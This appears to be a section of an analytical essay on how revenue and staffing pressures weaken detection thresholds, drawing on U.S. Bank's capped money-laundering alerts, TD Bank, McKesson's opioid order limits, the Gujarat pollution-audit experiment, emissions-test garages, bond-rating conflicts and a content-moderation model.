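Rules based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 require US banks to file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). At the time, a bank had to report transactions of $5,000 or more if it had "reason to suspect" that the money came from crime or that the customer was evading the reporting rules. It also had to report transactions for which it could find no reasonable explanation. The deadline was 30 days after the bank first detected the activity, or 60 days in some circumstances.

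"Reason to suspect" is a much weaker standard of proof than Meta's 95%. The consequences for the customer are also milder, since a report does not by itself stop a payment or close an account.

The *Complaint* (2018) by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes how U.S. Bank searched for suspicious activity with a commercial program called SearchSpace. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored account activity each month by how unusual it was for the customer. It added up the scores for each account or customer and raised alerts on the highest totals. The other tool, Queries, was a set of 22 rules for detecting particular signs of suspicious activity. An investigator reviewed each alert and decided whether the bank should file a report.

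### How staffing set the threshold

On the vendor's advice, the bank set Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of one for every account above a certain score. The invented figures below show the difference.

| | Accounts scoring 90 or more | Accounts scoring 80 to 89 | Reviews with a threshold of 80 | Lowest score reviewed with a cap of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
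| Quiet month | 100 | 400 | 500 | 80 |
| Busy month | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 90 |

In the busy month, the cap keeps the bank from investigating 1,000 accounts that it would have investigated a month earlier. As with Meta's revenue guardrail, the effective threshold rises when there is more wrongdoing.

The bank cut the monthly limit for Security Blanket from 1,500 alerts in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), an employee described as "a risk item" the fact that the number of query alerts under review increasingly depended only on "staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators. It paid them less than the market rate, and other banks hired them away.

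Another rule blocked new query alerts on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a report. A review of just three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,900 "productive" alerts. In June 2013, the bank's checks on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly including duplicates, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100.

### Below-threshold testing

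From 2007 the bank tested whether its limits were too tight. Staff sampled alerts that fell just outside the limit, and investigators reviewed them as if they had fallen within it. The limit is probably loose enough if almost none of the sampled alerts lead to a report, but if many do, the bank is missing suspicious activity that it could find with a little more work.

This method doesn't require calibrated scores, because it directly measures how often cases near the threshold turn out to be suspicious. Similarly, Meta could find out what its 95% rule means in practice by investigating a sample of advertisers it scores at 94%.

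In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had tested over the past year had led to a report, according to FinCEN. The U.S. Attorney's Office gives a range of 30% to 80%. Both figures can be correct if the rate varied between queries or rounds of testing.

Suppose that a review costs $200, an invented figure. If half of reviews led to a report, each additional report would have cost the bank $400. The maximum penalty for failing to file one was at least $25,000, and up to $100,000 for a large transaction. At $25,000, skipping the reviews saves money only if the chance of being penalized for each missing report is below 1.6%. The bank apparently either thought a penalty was very unlikely or didn't make the comparison.

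The test measures the success rate near the threshold, which is little guide to how much suspicious activity lies further down. If 1,000 alerts just below the threshold lead to 500 reports, the next 10,000 might lead to only another 500. The results also depend on the investigators' judgement, and overworked investigators have some reason to judge more alerts suspicious, since that would support hiring more staff.

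A consultant the bank hired in 2014 reached a similar conclusion. Of 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits for queries, 26 (38%) showed unusual activity that the consultant couldn't reasonably explain. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 50%. For Security Blanket, the share was 21 out of 97 (22%). The bank could therefore probably have found more suspicious activity with the same staff by moving some of their time from Security Blanket to queries.

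Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds after seeing the test results. The bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps. FinCEN concluded that the bank did so because the tests showed that it was failing to deal with a continuing problem. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer had warned in 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the results called for more reviews. Others can use bad results from below-threshold tests against a company, so a company that gets them is unlikely to keep testing voluntarily.

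### What the bank concealed

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), U.S. Bank's main regulator, had warned it several times not to fit its monitoring to the size of its staff. Managers responded by hiding the practice. When new officials took over the anti-money-laundering programme in 2012, their predecessors discouraged them from removing or disclosing the caps, and told them that regulators already knew about the caps and had at least tacitly approved them. One employee left resource limits out of the minutes of a meeting for fear of the OCC's reaction.

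In 2013, staff prepared a presentation warning the chief executive that "alert caps" could lead to missed reports and fines. The chief compliance officer removed references to the caps and added positive information about the programme. In a memo that year, the anti-money-laundering officer wrote that the programme relied on "smoke and mirrors" to deceive the OCC.

The bank also avoided the independent check of its software that the OCC had recommended. The employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the reviews himself, and a colleague signed them after reading his documentation. He told the colleague that outside auditors would cost at least "tens of thousands", and that the colleague would be enough until a regulator forced the bank to hire outsiders.

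The bank began to change course in June 2014, after questions from the OCC led its chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers.

The bank also failed to promptly report a customer it had been warned about. In 2011, an investigator looked into Scott Tucker, a longtime customer who ran an illegal payday lending business, and told supervisors that Tucker hid behind shell companies. The bank closed some of Tucker's accounts but left others open, and another $176 million from the business flowed in. It filed no report on Tucker until prosecutors sent it a subpoena in November 2013.

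### The look-back and the penalties

The bank later re-examined old transactions, mostly in six-month periods, to see what it had missed. This look-back produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. Lifting the caps and widening the queries accounted for 1,528 of the reports. Another 431 concerned Western Union transfers at the bank's branches, which the software had not monitored when the sender wasn't a customer. The look-back covered only part of the years of capping, so the total for the whole period must be higher.

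FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but required the bank to pay it only $70 million, counting payments to prosecutors towards the rest. U.S. Bancorp (2018) announced that it would pay $613 million in total. Sweet (2018) reported in *US Bank pays $613 million over money laundering charges* that $453 million would go to the Treasury through the prosecutors, $75 million to the OCC, $70 million to FinCEN and $15 million to the Federal Reserve. U.S. Bancorp said it regretted the deficiencies and had significantly increased its compliance staff.

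The $613 million in penalties would have paid for more than 1,200 additional investigators for five years, assuming each cost $100,000 a year. The caps therefore almost certainly cost the bank more than they saved, even though the penalties also covered the Tucker case and other failures. But the bank saved money every year, while the penalties came more than a decade after it first capped its alerts, and the managers who had kept costs down didn't have to pay them.

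In March 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and staff memos had described the team as "stretched dangerously thin". The law firm Paul, Weiss called the fine FinCEN's first against a bank compliance officer, in *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020). A personal fine gives managers a reason to object to a cap that saves their employer money, though it may also encourage them to report customers on very weak evidence.

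### TD Bank's flat budget

The penalties against U.S. Bank did not prevent a larger, bank-wide failure at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. Its executives had enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which the bank's budget was not to rise each year, even as its profits grew, according to the legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said the policy limited compliance spending.

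TD Bank added no new scenarios to its monitoring software from 2014 to 2022. It did not monitor most cheques or any domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, a network that banks use for payments such as wages and bills. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and five employees helped one of them.

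U.S. Bank scored accounts but ignored many of the high scores. TD Bank never scored most transactions, which had the same effect as an infinitely high threshold. Below-threshold testing could not have revealed this gap because the unmonitored transactions had no scores. TD Bank would have needed to sample the transactions its software left out.

TD Bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion and accept an independent monitor. FinCEN separately imposed a record $1.3 billion penalty and found that the bank had failed to report suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion.

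### The objection that banks already report too much

Stricter monitoring has drawbacks too. It could overwhelm investigators with false alarms, and the police with reports that banks file mainly to protect themselves, a practice known as defensive filing. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) reports that when the agency sought views on reform in 2020, concern about adding to the burden on financial institutions was widespread among commenters.

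U.S. Bank's look-back supports part of this objection. Only about 9% of the additional alerts led to a report, so investigators reviewed roughly ten false alarms for each report they filed. The rate may have been even lower for Security Blanket. The consultant estimated that raising its monthly limit from 500 alerts to 1,000 would have produced 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008. The higher limit would have added up to 16,500 alerts over that period, so perhaps only one in 29 would have led to a report.

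A false alarm at this stage takes up an investigator's time, whereas an advertiser wrongly flagged at Meta loses its account. At $200 per review, investigating the look-back's alerts would have cost about $4.8 million, or $2,300 per report. The average report covered transactions of about $340,000.

The figures are less useful for measuring defensive filing. A bank risks a penalty if it fails to report a suspicious transaction, but little if it files an unnecessary report. U.S. Bank was under an OCC order during the look-back and had a strong incentive to report doubtful cases, so 9% may overstate how often the alerts were worth reporting. Some reports from the earlier tests may also have been defensive, but even if half of them were, a quarter of the sampled transactions would still have deserved a report.

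Some reports are clearly useful. In September 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports that identified about $12.7 billion in suspected investment scams, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). These figures don't show what share of all reports helps the police.

More monitoring probably also leads to more account closures. In the 2009 memo describing U.S. Bank's staff as overstretched, the anti-money-laundering officer projected a 47% rise in alerts and a 160% rise in recommendations to close accounts. FinCEN did not report how many of those customers had done nothing wrong. The harm to innocent customers is a good reason to require strong evidence before closing an account, but a weaker reason not to investigate, since an investigation can also clear someone.

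U.S. Bank kept its caps on alerts where testing found many suspicious cases, whereas a bank that believes it investigates too much could raise its threshold where testing finds few.

### US policy in 2026

US regulators are now trying to reduce the burden on banks. In April 2026, FinCEN and three other agencies proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Banks would have to allocate resources according to risk, with more going to higher-risk customers. Under the Federal Reserve's proposal, which resembles the others, supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. The rules were still proposals in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether they would make supervision smarter or weaker.

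Caps like U.S. Bank's would probably still count as a systemic failure, because they affected the bank's main monitoring system for at least five years. FinCEN's proposal would explicitly allow banks to give lower risks less priority, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity, so a bank short of investigators might label a category of customers low-risk to avoid reviewing them. That could be harder for a supervisor to judge, but below-threshold testing would help. If half of a sample from that category led to suspicious activity reports, the label would be wrong.

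Regulators have also tried to help customers who lose their accounts. In September, five agencies clarified that a bank may tell a customer it closed or restricted their account over suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal whether it filed a report. On 17 November, FinCEN proposed changes to banks' checks on their customers. The FDIC (2026), a banking regulator, said the changes would give banks more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats.

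Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury was also considering higher dollar thresholds for reporting suspicious activity and cash transactions, and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Higher thresholds would spare banks many reports on small transactions, however likely those transactions were to involve crime. A long relationship may be some evidence that a customer is honest, but U.S. Bank had known Scott Tucker for years.

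## McKesson's order limits for pharmacies buying opioids

American drug distributors must tell the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) when a pharmacy orders an unusual quantity of opioids, much as banks must report suspicious activity. McKesson and two rivals, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, supply about 90% of the opioids distributed in the United States. McKesson set a separate order limit for each pharmacy and could raise it just before the pharmacy reached it, whereas U.S. Bank capped its total number of alerts.

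### The duty to report suspicious orders

The Controlled Substances Act aims to prevent diversion, the transfer of legally prescribed drugs to illegal uses. *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025), an opinion from the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia, explains that the law requires distributors to have a system for detecting orders that are unusually large, unusually frequent or far from a pharmacy's normal pattern, and to report those orders to the DEA. Distributors must then either refuse to ship each order or investigate it, and may ship it only if they find that diversion is unlikely.

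A distributor should need much less suspicion to report an order than to refuse it, because a mistaken refusal can leave patients without medicine. Similarly, a bank should need less suspicion to report a customer than to close an account. McKesson used the same limit to decide whether to report an order and whether to refuse it, so when it raised the limit to let an order through, the order no longer triggered a report.

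### From one limit for all to one for each pharmacy

McKesson set its first limits in 2007, at 8,000 doses a month for each of four drugs, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018). The limits were the same for every customer, and the policy did not tell staff to block orders that exceeded them. One West Virginia pharmacy, Sav-Rite No. 1, was receiving about 289,500 hydrocodone pills a month, 36 times the limit. McKesson's staff flagged the pharmacy in May 2007 but did not visit until November, and the company shipped it about two million more pills in between.

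In May 2008, McKesson paid $13.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders, including hundreds from pharmacies that filled illegal online prescriptions. It then limited how much of each family of drugs a pharmacy could buy per month. Its system automatically blocked any order above the limit, and the pharmacy could not buy more drugs from that family until the next month.

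The new limits stopped some orders. McKesson's chief executive told Congress that the company had blocked more than a million orders for controlled substances since 2008, according to Mintz's *House EC on Combating the Opioid Epidemic 5.8.18* (2018). But McKesson didn't report an order to the DEA just because it had blocked it. Its practice was to report only customers it had stopped supplying. Between May 2008 and July 2013, it blocked 1,934 orders for hydrocodone and oxycodone from West Virginia pharmacies and reported none of them to the DEA as suspicious.

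McKesson told the committee that it had sent the DEA long printouts of large orders, but that some local DEA offices had asked it to stop because the printouts were overloading their fax machines. It said it understood that the DEA wanted the names of problem pharmacies instead. That may be true, but in December 2007 the DEA had written to every distributor, saying they must report suspicious orders when they discover them.

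### How the limits rose

McKesson's distribution centre in Aurora, Colorado, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances from June 2008 to May 2013. It reported 16 as suspicious, or about one in 100,000, according to the DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*. All 16 were connected to one episode involving a customer that McKesson had recently dropped.

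The government alleged that the centre kept the number low by manipulating its limits. It said the centre raised some limits when pharmacies asked, raised others without a request when it saw that a pharmacy was getting close, and set some so high at the outset that the pharmacy would never reach them.

Most pharmacy orders are routine, so a low reporting rate doesn't prove much by itself. The figures from McKesson's centre in Methuen, Massachusetts, are stronger evidence because they cover only very large orders. According to the DEA, the centre processed thousands of oxycodone and hydrocodone orders that were more than ten times the average size from May 2008 to April 2013, and reported none of them. Some probably came from large pharmacies with many patients, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

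Limits could also rise without anyone deciding to raise them. McKesson set a pharmacy's limit by multiplying its average past purchases by a set number. AmerisourceBergen similarly used three times the monthly average over the previous four months. Under that formula, a pharmacy that had been buying 10,000 pills a month would have a limit of 30,000. If it then ordered just under that limit for a month, and the distributor recalculated monthly, its new limit would be almost 45,000.

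| Month | Average of the previous four months | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 23,750 | 71,250 |
| 4 | about 39,100 | about 117,200 |

The pharmacy's purchases grow more than tenfold in four months without triggering a review. Cardinal's formula avoided this problem by setting the limit at four times the average for pharmacies of a similar size. But Keenan notes that Cardinal often raised a pharmacy's limit when the pharmacy came close to it.

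### Who approved the increases

Some McKesson employees said they followed set procedures to investigate a pharmacy before raising its limit, but others called the increases "almost automatic". In one case, McKesson appears to have raised a pharmacy's limit by roughly 30% because the pharmacy was aggressively marketing its opioid business to doctors. That marketing should have prompted an investigation. One of the doctors, Philip Fisher, later lost his medical licence for overprescribing.

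Keenan does not say who approved the increases. The best evidence that salespeople had a role is a rule in McKesson's 2017 settlement with the government barring the sales department from having the final say over any limit. The government probably wouldn't have insisted on this if it thought salespeople had no influence, but the rule doesn't show how often they got their way.

The evidence from McKesson's rivals is more direct. Under Cardinal's 2008 policy, its sales team helped the compliance staff evaluate customers who had hit their limits, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. At AmerisourceBergen, an employee warned pharmacies that they were close to their limits so they could request an increase and avoid having "a bunch of orders" reported to the DEA.

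A pharmacy that keeps reaching its limit is a possible source of diversion, but a salesperson may see it as a growing customer. If the salesperson can raise the limit, investigators may never hear about the pharmacy. An auditor could check for this by counting how often a distributor raised a limit just before a pharmacy reached it, and how often it refused a request for an increase.

### The 2017 settlement

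In January 2017, McKesson agreed to pay $150 million, about 11 times its 2008 penalty. It also had to suspend sales of controlled substances from distribution centres in Colorado, Ohio, Michigan and Florida for several years, and hire an independent monitor, the first in a settlement of this kind. The suspensions may have deterred the company more than the fine did, because they stopped sales that a high limit protects.

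In an agreement published by the Department of Justice, McKesson acknowledged that at various times since 2009 it had not identified or reported certain orders that it should have detected as suspicious. This admission is narrower than the government's allegation that the Aurora centre had raised limits to avoid reporting.

McKesson had already begun to change its system in 2013, the year the DEA served a warrant for records from Aurora. It granted fewer limit increases, and in August it reported a suspicious order from a West Virginia pharmacy for the first time. By December 2017 it had filed more than 10,000 such reports. Yet its shipments of hydrocodone and oxycodone to the state rose from 26.4 million doses in 2012 to 40.7 million in 2015. This shows that a company can file thousands of reports and still ship more opioids, but it doesn't prove that McKesson's new limits were too loose,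 because the company may have won customers from other distributors.

### Combining data from rival distributors

A pharmacy can stay within each distributor's limit by splitting its orders among several distributors. If three distributors each set a limit of 10,000 pills, a pharmacy can buy 9,000 from each and receive 27,000 without triggering a review. The DEA told distributors in 2006 and 2007 that ordering the same drug from several suppliers was a warning sign, but a distributor's sales records don't include a pharmacy's purchases from its rivals.

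Under a national opioid settlement in 2022, McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) agreed to fund a clearinghouse to collect and analyse data from distributors and possibly pharmacies. With this data, a distributor could compare a pharmacy's total purchases with its limit. It might also learn that a rival had cut off a new customer, which would make it harder for pharmacies to shop around for a lenient distributor. McKesson writes that access to the clearinghouse "will serve to strengthen" its controls, which suggests the benefits are still to come.

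The clearinghouse would not stop a distributor from raising its limits. The DEA already had a database of opioid shipments from all distributors, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee found that the agency had failed to use it proactively.

### The case for flexible limits

Distributors say they must balance preventing diversion against supplying patients. An AmerisourceBergen spokesperson called this "a legal and ethical tightrope", according to Legal Newsline. Limits on a whole pharmacy are a crude way to strike that balance, because they don't distinguish between prescriptions.

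Suppose a pharmacy's honest patients need 15,000 pills a month, a corrupt doctor's patients want another 10,000, and the limit is 20,000. If demand is steady, the pharmacy runs out about four fifths of the way through the month. The limit blocks 2,000 pills for the corrupt doctor's patients and 3,000 for the honest ones. People who take opioids can become physically dependent on them, so a sudden gap can cause withdrawal as well as pain. A fixed limit would also cause shortages at a pharmacy that starts serving a hospice or takes on patients from a pharmacy that has closed.

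Distributors therefore need a way to raise limits. But concern for patients doesn't explain the missing reports, since a distributor can report an order, investigate it and then ship it if it seems legitimate. Investigating the prescribing doctors would also help honest patients more than blocking the whole pharmacy. In Cabell County, West Virginia, the top 1% of prescribers accounted for over 40% of opioid doses in a given year, and an expert testified that distributors had access to data that would have identified such doctors.

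Distributors also complain that the rules were unclear. The DEA never prescribed a formula for the limits, and it did not object when the three companies showed it their systems. Keenan accepts that raising a limit did not explicitly violate any DEA regulation. This makes it harder to blame McKesson for setting the wrong limits, but it is a weaker defence against the allegation that McKesson circumvented its own limits.

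### The Huntington litigation

The city of Huntington and surrounding Cabell County sued the three distributors in 2017, accusing them of creating a public nuisance by shipping far more opioids than patients legitimately needed. The companies had distributed 81 million pills in the county over eight years, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court overturns West Virginia landmark opioid lawsuit decision*. The city and county wanted $2.5 billion for a 15-year programme of prevention and treatment.

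Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors in 2022 after a trial without a jury. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the distribution of prescription drugs. He also found that the companies had substantially complied with their duties, which he interpreted as avoiding pharmacies that were in effect part of the illegal market.

The appeals court overturned the judgment in October 2025. Keenan held that nuisance law could apply and that distributors must look for suspicious signs in every order, because much of the damage has been done by the time a pharmacy is plainly serving the illegal market. She told Faber to consider the companies' pattern of raising limits. In one example from the evidence, a Cabell County pharmacy exceeded AmerisourceBergen's limit 775 times between 2007 and 2011, and the company reported only 16 of those orders. AmerisourceBergen may have cleared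 the rest after proper checks, but a court would need to see what those checks were.

In November 2026, Faber again ruled for the distributors. He wrote that "overprescribing—and not illegal prescribing" drove the volume of opioids (quoted in Jenkins, 2026, *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*). Most doctors had acted in good faith under the medical standards of the time, and distributors received bulk orders without seeing individual prescriptions. In Faber's view, the plaintiffs essentially argued that the volume was unreasonable in itself, and they had not proved it.

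Faber's argument is strongest on causation. If nearly all the pills were prescribed in good faith, stricter limits would mostly have kept patients from getting pills their doctors wanted them to have. More reports might have helped the DEA find the exceptions, such as Fisher and another Cabell County doctor, Deleno Webb, who together prescribed more than 24 million doses over about two decades. But the DEA did little with the data it already had, so it might not have acted on the reports either.

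The plaintiffs' lawyer said they would appeal. Huntington and Cabell County have since settled with McKesson and Cardinal for $38 million, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Huntington, Cabell Settle Opioid Lawsuit With 2 Distributors* (2026). That is about 1.5% of the $2.5 billion they had sought from all three distributors. Carrier Management (2025) reported that West Virginia communities had stayed out of the national settlement hoping to recover more.

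## Models and experiments on who pays the inspector

The cases so far came to light because a regulator, prosecutor or reporter suspected wrongdoing. A company that gave up revenue to keep a strict threshold would have attracted no such attention, so the cases can't show how often revenue loosens a threshold, or by how much. Economists have studied the effect of revenue on strictness more systematically among pollution auditors, garages that test cars and agencies that rate bonds. These inspectors are often paid by the people they inspect, and risk losing that income if they are strict.

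### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. An auditor who filed a false report could lose their certificate, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The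 regulator considered the reports useless and gave them little more than a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system in which the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

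The colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The table gives the share of readings for particulates, an air pollutant, that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | According to the auditors | According to the rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system seem to have invented figures just low enough to pass. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%.

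Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the central fund paid them than when the plant did. The improvement therefore didn't come just from more honest auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

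The result on pollution is less secure than the one on reporting. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the overall effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

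The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often remained above the limit. Honest inspections probably affected these plants most because they were the most likely to face serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half.

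The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since the pollution auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could pocket higher pay without improving their work if nobody checked it, and checks would do little if plants could still choose the most lenient auditor. The experiment was also short, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

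The rechecks worked much like U.S. Bank's below-threshold testing, except that outsiders carried them out and the auditors could not stop them. By a tentative estimate, the whole reform, including the rechecks, cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. Gujarat's regulator approved a similar system in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study.

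### Garages that pass polluting cars

New York State lets drivers choose who tests their cars' emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether garages passed more cars when other garages were nearby, using data from 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other testing sites from 2007 to 2010.

Garages had good reason to be lenient. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but a regular customer could be worth far more in service and repairs, which cost over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

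Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the area and the car's model, age and mileage. Since about 7% of cars failed, one more rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. The true effect is probably larger, because drivers can go further than 0.2 miles to find a lenient garage and because the first nearby rival seems to have about three times the effect of the average one.

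Even so, competition from nearby garages probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older type of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The 39,000 extra passes equal only about 2% of the failures that garages recorded. But the worst 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions, or ten times the average per car. If the 39,000 cars were among them, they polluted as much as 390,000 average cars.

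The researchers did not observe any garage cheating, so they looked for patterns that cheating would explain:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose. They did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect on newer ones.
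- It made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.
- Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did.

It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all these patterns. But garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't definitively prove that competition caused the higher pass rates.

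The fixed price may have made matters worse, because a new garage couldn't attract customers with a discount and leniency was one of the few things it could offer. Meta's Chinese agencies competed similarly by advertising a lower chance of suspension.

### Bond ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the company or government that issues a bond usually pays for them. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as its rival Moody's already did.

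Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's, but after the switch they rose until the gap disappeared. The increase was limited to the bonds on which S&P had most to gain from being generous, which were those likely to bring in higher fees or with lower credit quality.

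The study shows that ratings rose, but they didn't necessarily become less accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that once agencies charged issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. One possible reason is that the fees paid for more research.

Evidence from India is harder to explain in this way. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, found that agencies gave higher ratings to issuers that also bought other services from them. These issuers defaulted more often, although a higher rating should mean a lower risk. Both effects grew with the amount the issuer paid. Even if weak companies are more likely to buy such services, an agency doing its job should have rated them lower.

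Some loans become more expensive if a credit rating agency downgrades the borrower. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade companies with such loans when a downgrade would raise the companies' borrowing costs. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients, and it persisted after recent settlements between the major agencies and the US government.

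Making investors pay doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* found that Egan-Jones gave overly optimistic ratings to companies in which many of its clients had invested, which may partly explain the mixed result. Investors who already hold a bond may want a high rating for it, whereas Gujarat's central fund had nothing to gain from a low pollution reading.

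### How advertising and subscriptions affect moderation

A social media platform sets its own rules and decides who has broken them. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how strict a platform would be if it cared only about profit.

The model has a single platform. Its potential users are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme), and their posts are as extreme as they are. A user at point *x* gets a benefit of α*x* from posting, so the most extreme users benefit most. Everyone can get a benefit of up to *v* from reading, but loses some of it for each post more extreme than their own. People leave if using the platform makes them worse off overall.

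The platform chooses a cut-off and removes every post above it. An advertising platform earns a fixed amount per user and wants as many users as possible. A subscription platform charges everyone the same fee and may prefer fewer users who will each pay more. When users care enough about reading compared with posting, the best cut-off is √(2*v*) for the advertising platform and √(2*v*/3) for the subscription platform.

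The next table gives the results for *v* = 0.25 and α = 0.2. In the last row, the classifier correctly classifies 85% of posts on each side of the cut-off, and a user loses 0.3 when a post is removed.

| | Share of people who use the platform | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, no moderation | 47% | The most extreme 47% |
| Advertising, perfect classifier | 71% | The mildest 71% |
| Subscriptions, perfect classifier | 41% | The mildest 41% |
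| Best outcome for users as a whole, perfect classifier | 61% | The mildest 61% |
| Advertising, 85% accurate classifier | 81% | The mildest 66% and the most extreme 15% |

Without moderation, extreme posts drive away the milder half of the users. The advertising platform wins them all back by removing the most extreme 29%. It stops there because a stricter cut-off would lose users without attracting new ones. The subscription platform goes further because the remaining users will pay more for a site with fewer posts they dislike.

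However, subscription platforms are not always stricter. As α rises and people care more about posting, the subscription platform is the first to stop moderating altogether. Its fee has already driven away many of the mildest users, who object most to extreme posts, so it gains less from removing those posts.

The last row shows why an advertising platform may not want a better classifier. The most extreme users enjoy the site enough to stay even though the platform removes 85% of their posts. They bring in as much advertising revenue as anyone else, and too few of their posts survive to drive many mild users away. A perfect classifier would make the most extreme users leave and cut the platform's revenue by about an eighth, even if the technology were free.

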